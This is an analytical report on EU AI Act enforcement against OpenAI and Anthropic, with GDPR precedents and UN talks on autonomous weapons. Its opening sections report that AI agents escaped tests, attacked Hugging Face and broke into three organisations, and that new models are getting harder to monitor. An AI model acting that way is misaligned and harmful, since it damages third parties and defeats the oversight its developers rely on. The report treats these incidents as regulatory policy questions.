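The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among them, though the Commission did not publish a list. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for finished AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 does not give model developers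 that choice.

The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes, which included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic had disclosed its models carried out during tests. It asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

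Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the two companies in December, or perhaps January. Its sources are anonymous, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not fined any model developer under the Act.

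The Commission is also short of people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 140 staff by an earlier Agence Europe count, 40 of them working on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that 38 more were joining. The campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

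With so few staff, the Commission mostly has to take the companies' word. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the means to check them, for instance on how much compute a company used. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, who could help more than extra staff because an engineer knows which tests a company skipped.

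### Do the rules cover a laboratory's own tests?

The first big case may depend on whether the AI Act applies when a model escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question. Lawyers disagree on the answer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also exclude a model that a company uses purely for internal work, as long as products for others don't depend on it and it doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU.

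Supporters of a wider reading can point to Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The facts may matter as much as the law's wording. According to Stan, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly rely on an exemption for work before release. The Commission has also asked whether the attacks affected organisations in the EU. If they did, that would weaken any argument that the models were purely internal.

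If the courts adopt the narrow reading, a company could train a dangerous model in California and test it for months before EU law applied. The duty to prevent escapes would then begin after some of the riskiest experiments were over.

### A postponement and a new ban

The EU has delayed the Act's strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. The delay was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before the duties were due to begin. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

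| Applies from | Rule | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First banned practices, such as social scoring | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | Duties of general-purpose model developers | 3% or €15 million |
| August 2026 | Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes need labels | 3% or €15 million |
| December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfake tools | 7% or €35 million |
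| December 2027, previously August 2026 | High-risk systems in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas | 3% or €15 million |
| August 2028, previously August 2027 | High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices | 3% or €15 million |

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

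Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban is worth having, but large developers can easily comply because few of them depend on such tools.

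### What data protection law shows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the longest-running test of whether EU digital law can bind foreign companies. It applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

The GDPR produced a Brussels effect. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Websites cut back their connections to outside technology companies, such as those that track visitors, including websites the law did not cover. But shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside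 the law's reach.

Fines have been large but have taken years. A company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the data protection regulator in the country where that headquarters is, which for Meta, Google and Apple is Ireland. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. His case led the Court of Justice to strike down two EU-US data agreements, in 2015 and 2020. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers. Two months later the Commission approved a third agreement, so Meta never had to stop.

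That case was a partial success, because the United States made concessions to get the third agreement. In 2022 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that limited what intelligence agencies could collect and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. EU law had put pressure on a foreign government through the companies that needed EU permission, though a later president can change the order.

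EU law is harder to enforce against companies with no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no European office. French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million, noted that the company had not changed its behaviour after the earlier fines, and said it would investigate whether its directors could be held personally responsible. The EU has more leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have offices in Dublin and many European customers.

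Threatening companies' access to the market worked faster than fines. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer notices and a form that let Europeans object to OpenAI training on their data. In January 2025 the same regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, but Italians could still download the model weights that the company publishes.

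Under the GDPR, a company can end up with a slow national regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Enforcement of these rules therefore depends on a single office, which answers to a Commission that also negotiates trade with the United States.

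The Commission's cases against online platforms have moved somewhat faster. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to do enough against illegal goods, and ChatGPT now faces tougher rules under the same law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). In September, two months after its €890 million fine, Google changed its search results so that its own services no longer came first, which is more useful to a regulator than the money.

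### Products that stay away

A company can also obey EU law by not selling in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple held back its main AI features from European iPhones for several months, citing the law that had made it open its app store. Some of these delays may have been bargaining moves, since a company that wants softer rules gains if Europeans feel left out. Either way the rules were binding, but Europeans got fewer products and the companies did not change what they sold elsewhere.

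Withdrawing a dangerous AI model from the EU market protects Europe only partly. It stops people there from buying the model to plan an attack, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can still break into a server in Munich.

The US government can also cut off the supply. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order, and that Virkkunen protested that Europe was "not a security risk". The United States dropped its restrictions within weeks, but members of the European Parliament were still worried enough to question Anthropic in July about American control over access to such models, as White reports. A European threat to refuse a product loses some force if the US government can cut off access to it.

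The Act also exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an army must still meet the EU's rules for the public version. But the Act doesn't cover a model that a company builds only for the Pentagon, or the Chinese army's use of its own models. It therefore can't slow military competition in AI, which is the kind governments care about most.

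### Pressure from Washington

Trump regards European digital law as an attack on American companies. After the July fine on Google, he accused the EU of "robbing" them and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. In December 2025 his administration had already barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The same month, the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course.

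Retaliation could cost Europe far more than a fine brings in. The EU sold the United States more than €500 billion of goods in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would be over €5 billion a year, more than five times the Google fine. American buyers would pay part of it, but carmakers in Germany and drug companies in Ireland would still press their governments to make the Commission back down.

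The evidence on whether such pressure works is mixed. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine over Google's advertising business for several days, reportedly because its trade chief feared it would endanger a deal on car tariffs, and then imposed the full €2.95 billion. It also fined X, and fined Google again. The Commission says its digital laws apply to companies from any country, and the AliExpress fine supports that. But outsiders cannot count the cases it decided not to open. Political conditions may also be shifting. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI rules, though it would take time.

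### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that EU law can bind foreign AI companies would be a decision against a leading American or Chinese developer that the EU's courts uphold. Courts do overturn such decisions. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power. The EU's lower court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. A judgment on the escapes would also decide whether EU law applies to a model before its release.

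If a developer changed how it tests or secures a model because the Commission told it to, and kept the change for customers outside Europe, that would be better evidence of the law's effect than a fine alone. Even complying with an order may change little. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, but Microsoft sold it at the same price as the full version and hardly anyone bought it. It will also be hard to prove that the AI Act caused a change. OpenAI paused a model in August over cybersecurity concerns, but after the Hugging Face attack it had plenty of reasons to do that without the Act. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

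The Commission's requests about training data may give a clearer answer sooner. The companies that received them had gone a year without publishing the summary that EU law requires, and they have little commercial reason to publish one. If most do so in the coming months, the requests will be the most likely reason, and readers outside Europe will be able to see the summaries too. Compliance by Chinese developers that publish their weights would be the strongest evidence, because the Commission has the least power over them.

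## Can rules be agreed in time, and do they last?

The EU took a little over three years to turn the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act into law, and the Commission had to wait two more before it could fine a model developer. UN members have talked about autonomous weapons for more than thirteen years and still haven't decided whether to write a binding rule. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armies have moved closer to using them during that time, so the talks are a good test of whether diplomats can keep up with a technology.

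### The call for a pause

The talks began with Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). Heyns, a South African lawyer who advised the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, noted that governments able to build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. This did not reassure him, because armies had at first used aircraft only for surveillance, then began bombing once it gave them an advantage. Citing Collingridge, he argued that governments should act early because the weapons' makers and owners would later resist control.

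UN expert Heyns asked all states to stop making, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on a framework for them, according to CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*. He also recorded the opposing view that such robots, if properly limited, might make war more humane.

Later in 2013 governments took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its 128 parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. The choice made sense because in 1995 the parties had banned lasers designed to blind people before any army was known to have used them in battle. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a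 formal group of government experts.

### What the consensus rule did

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a text and they decided independently, the chance that nobody would object would be only about 28%, whereas the text would almost certainly pass under a two-thirds rule. In practice, objections come mostly from the same few governments. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty.

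At the review conference of December 2021, 68 states wanted a legal instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Haber24's Turkish report *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. The conference agreed only to "intensify" the work. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called this a missed opportunity in its closing statement (ICRC (2021)).

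In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the group had to work by consensus and met for ten days a year. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

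Supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, but the resolution only arranged more consultations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate for treaty talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a text that did call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Neither resolution obliged any government to negotiate.

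The experts finished their elements early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text says human judgement and control are needed to comply with international law. Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on changes. The final version no longer covers the design and development of the weapons, and it drops the requirements that they be predictable, reliable and traceable. These cuts matter because engineers can test a weapon's predictability before it reaches a battlefield. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

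### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it would have let observers such as the EU and campaign groups take part. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

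The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so under the mandate the parties are to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to write it, and they will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They must again work by consensus. The procedural fight took up so much time that the conference never reviewed how well governments were following the convention's existing rules.

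Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting in The Guardian. But Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. A majority vote would therefore have stopped Russia from delaying the talks, but it would not have persuaded several of the countries that build these weapons to accept binding rules. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, although both had abstained in October.

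Some opponents of a new treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. A commander must not attack civilians, whatever the weapon, and remains responsible for the attack. Supporters reply that existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will attack, or for how long it may search. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. Such rules would be clearer than existing law, but compliance would be hard to verify because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

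Even if the experts agree on a binding text in 2028, it would probably not apply until about 2031, eighteen years after Heyns asked for a pause. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it, and the last two new ones, on blinding lasers and on unexploded munitions, each took effect about three years after adoption.

### The landmine treaty

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider leaving the consensus forum, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Governments have done this before, over landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on the weapons but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted stronger rules, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a ban.

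Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and governments finished the text at a conference in Oslo in September 1997 that lasted less than three weeks. The conference's rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and for the right to postpone some duties for nine years. The others refused, and the Americans left. Under the consensus procedure of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the conference would have had to accept those terms or fail. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

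The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but all five are parties to the weaker 1996 rules negotiated by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which require mines to be detectable and those scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves.

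Supporters of the ban say it also restrained countries that had not joined it by making mines disreputable. The United States hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War, though it had little need for them in the wars it fought. In November 2024 President Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

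### Why five countries left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armies needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, announced the same plan two weeks later. Mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army, and Russia had never given them up. The three Baltic states had left by the end of 2025, Finland by January 2026 and Poland by February.

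The five countries that left were a small share of the treaty's 166 parties, but they were among the members with most reason to want mines. Most of the others have no hostile army on their border, so their continued membership is weaker evidence of the treaty's strength. Norway is an exception because it also borders Russia and chose to stay. The treaty did affect some of the five before they left. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines that it would presumably have kept otherwise.

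The treaty's exit clause probably encouraged these governments to leave early. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The text does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected. Ukraine also could not rely on the general rule that lets parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, because Russia was not a party.

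A treaty on autonomous weapons written outside the CCW would face the same pressure sooner. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines in 1997, but they are now buying more autonomous weapons each year. Such a treaty might still be worth having if it covered only the weapons that armies value least, such as those that behave unpredictably. The countries closest to Russia would be unlikely to sign if it also banned drones that can steer themselves to a tank after the enemy jams the radio link.

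### What governments have built on AI

The UN has moved faster on civilian AI, mostly by creating bodies without binding powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military uses. The panel may assess evidence but not prescribe policy. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, it found that AI capabilities were growing faster than governments' ability to understand, test or regulate them. It added that the research needed to write good rules was also lagging, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*.

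The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an AI fund, a network for training and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. Governments and companies can choose whether to join these. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (Biometric Update) reports that the General Assembly holds an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Dialogue, in May 2027. The Assembly doesn't adopt resolutions at informal meetings. Singapore's proposed convention would need a mandate to begin. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the Assembly to provide one.

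Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries suspected talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done with nuclear technology. She thinks agreement on the need to manage AI's risks has grown since then.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization may appeal to the same countries. China proposed it in July 2025 as a way to share AI technology and align national rules and standards. Setting up such an organisation is much quicker than agreeing on limits. China's description of its purpose mentions no powers such as inspecting laboratories or fining developers.

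The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 contains more demanding commitments for AI companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also committed to safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and checks by independent evaluators.

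The declaration has no legal force, and neither would any statement from the AI summit in Barbados the same month. But published test results would be useful even without a penalty, because customers and regulators would notice if a company promised comparable tests and then published none. If the company's public promise misled its customers, a court could also get involved under the consumer laws that many countries already have.

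### The one treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would be legally binding, unlike any of those initiatives. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must assess risks, tell people when they are dealing with a machine and offer remedies to those it harms. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In September the convention was still not in force.

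The convention has three large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention might therefore cover an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another organisation, but lawyers would argue about it, as they do over the EU's AI Act. Finally, each government can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks in some other way.

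Enforcement is weak too. Parties to the convention report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports but cannot impose fines. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, so even if the convention took effect, it would impose no duties on the US government regarding OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How long rules take

The table shows the time from the first formal proposal or organised call for a rule to the date the rule took effect, rounded to whole years.

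| Rule | First proposed | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | 11 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1997 | 28 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1989 | 6 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | 1992 | 1999 | 6 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | No text yet | 13 so far |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | Not by September 2026 | 7 so far |
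| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 3 |

The starting dates are open to argument. Counted from 1974, when chemists first warned about CFCs, the Montreal Protocol took fourteen years. Counted from Axworthy's invitation, the Ottawa landmine treaty took less than two and a half. Governments often write a text quickly once they have decided they want one, and spend most of the time reaching that decision.

Inspections add to the delay. Governments banned germ weapons within seven years by leaving out inspectors, while the chemical weapons ban, which includes inspections, took 28. The Cold War explains part of that gap. The INF Treaty had intrusive inspections and still took less than seven years from President Reagan's first proposal in 1981, but only the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree.

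AI can change a lot in six years. Six years before December 2026, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at long multiplication. A treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol could address the wrong risks by the time it took effect. The EU's AI Act took less time than any of the treaties, partly because a minority of governments couldn't block it by refusing to ratify it. Even so, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

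### Updating the numbers instead

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that negotiators don't have to foresee the technology, because they can put general duties in the main text and keep the thresholds, tests and lists in annexes that officials can revise without new ratifications. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments work this way. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can itself change the threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

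If such a procedure is slow, a compute cap can become far too loose before it is revised. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a cap that takes six months to revise will be about 1.7 times too loose by then. The Montreal Protocol's parties meet once a year, so a problem that appears just after a meeting could wait eighteen months for a binding change, and a cap revised on that schedule would be nearly five times too loose. The chemical weapons treaty took even longer to change. Its parties added Novichok agents to their list in November 2019, twenty months after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. A compute cap revised at that pace would be about ten times too loose by the time the new limit took effect.

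Annual reviews, with the emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty available between them, would keep the rules from falling far behind the technology. Governments would have to trust the agency's head with that power, which the Security Council's permanent members have never given a UN official over their own industries.

Technical bodies can also write the details of rules faster than diplomats can. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, increased its projects on the security of AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. Its standards can specify how a system identifies itself and what records it keeps. National governments still have to make the standards compulsory, inspect companies and punish those that ignore them.

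An easy procedure doesn't help if a powerful government opposes the rule. The shipping charge that Washington stalled at the IMO was an amendment to an annex of an existing treaty, so it needed no new ratifications, and states that did nothing would have counted as accepting it. But the United States made its threats before the vote, so the amendment did not reach the acceptance stage.

Officials can also loosen a rule as quickly as they can tighten it. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, took only eight months from proposal to law.
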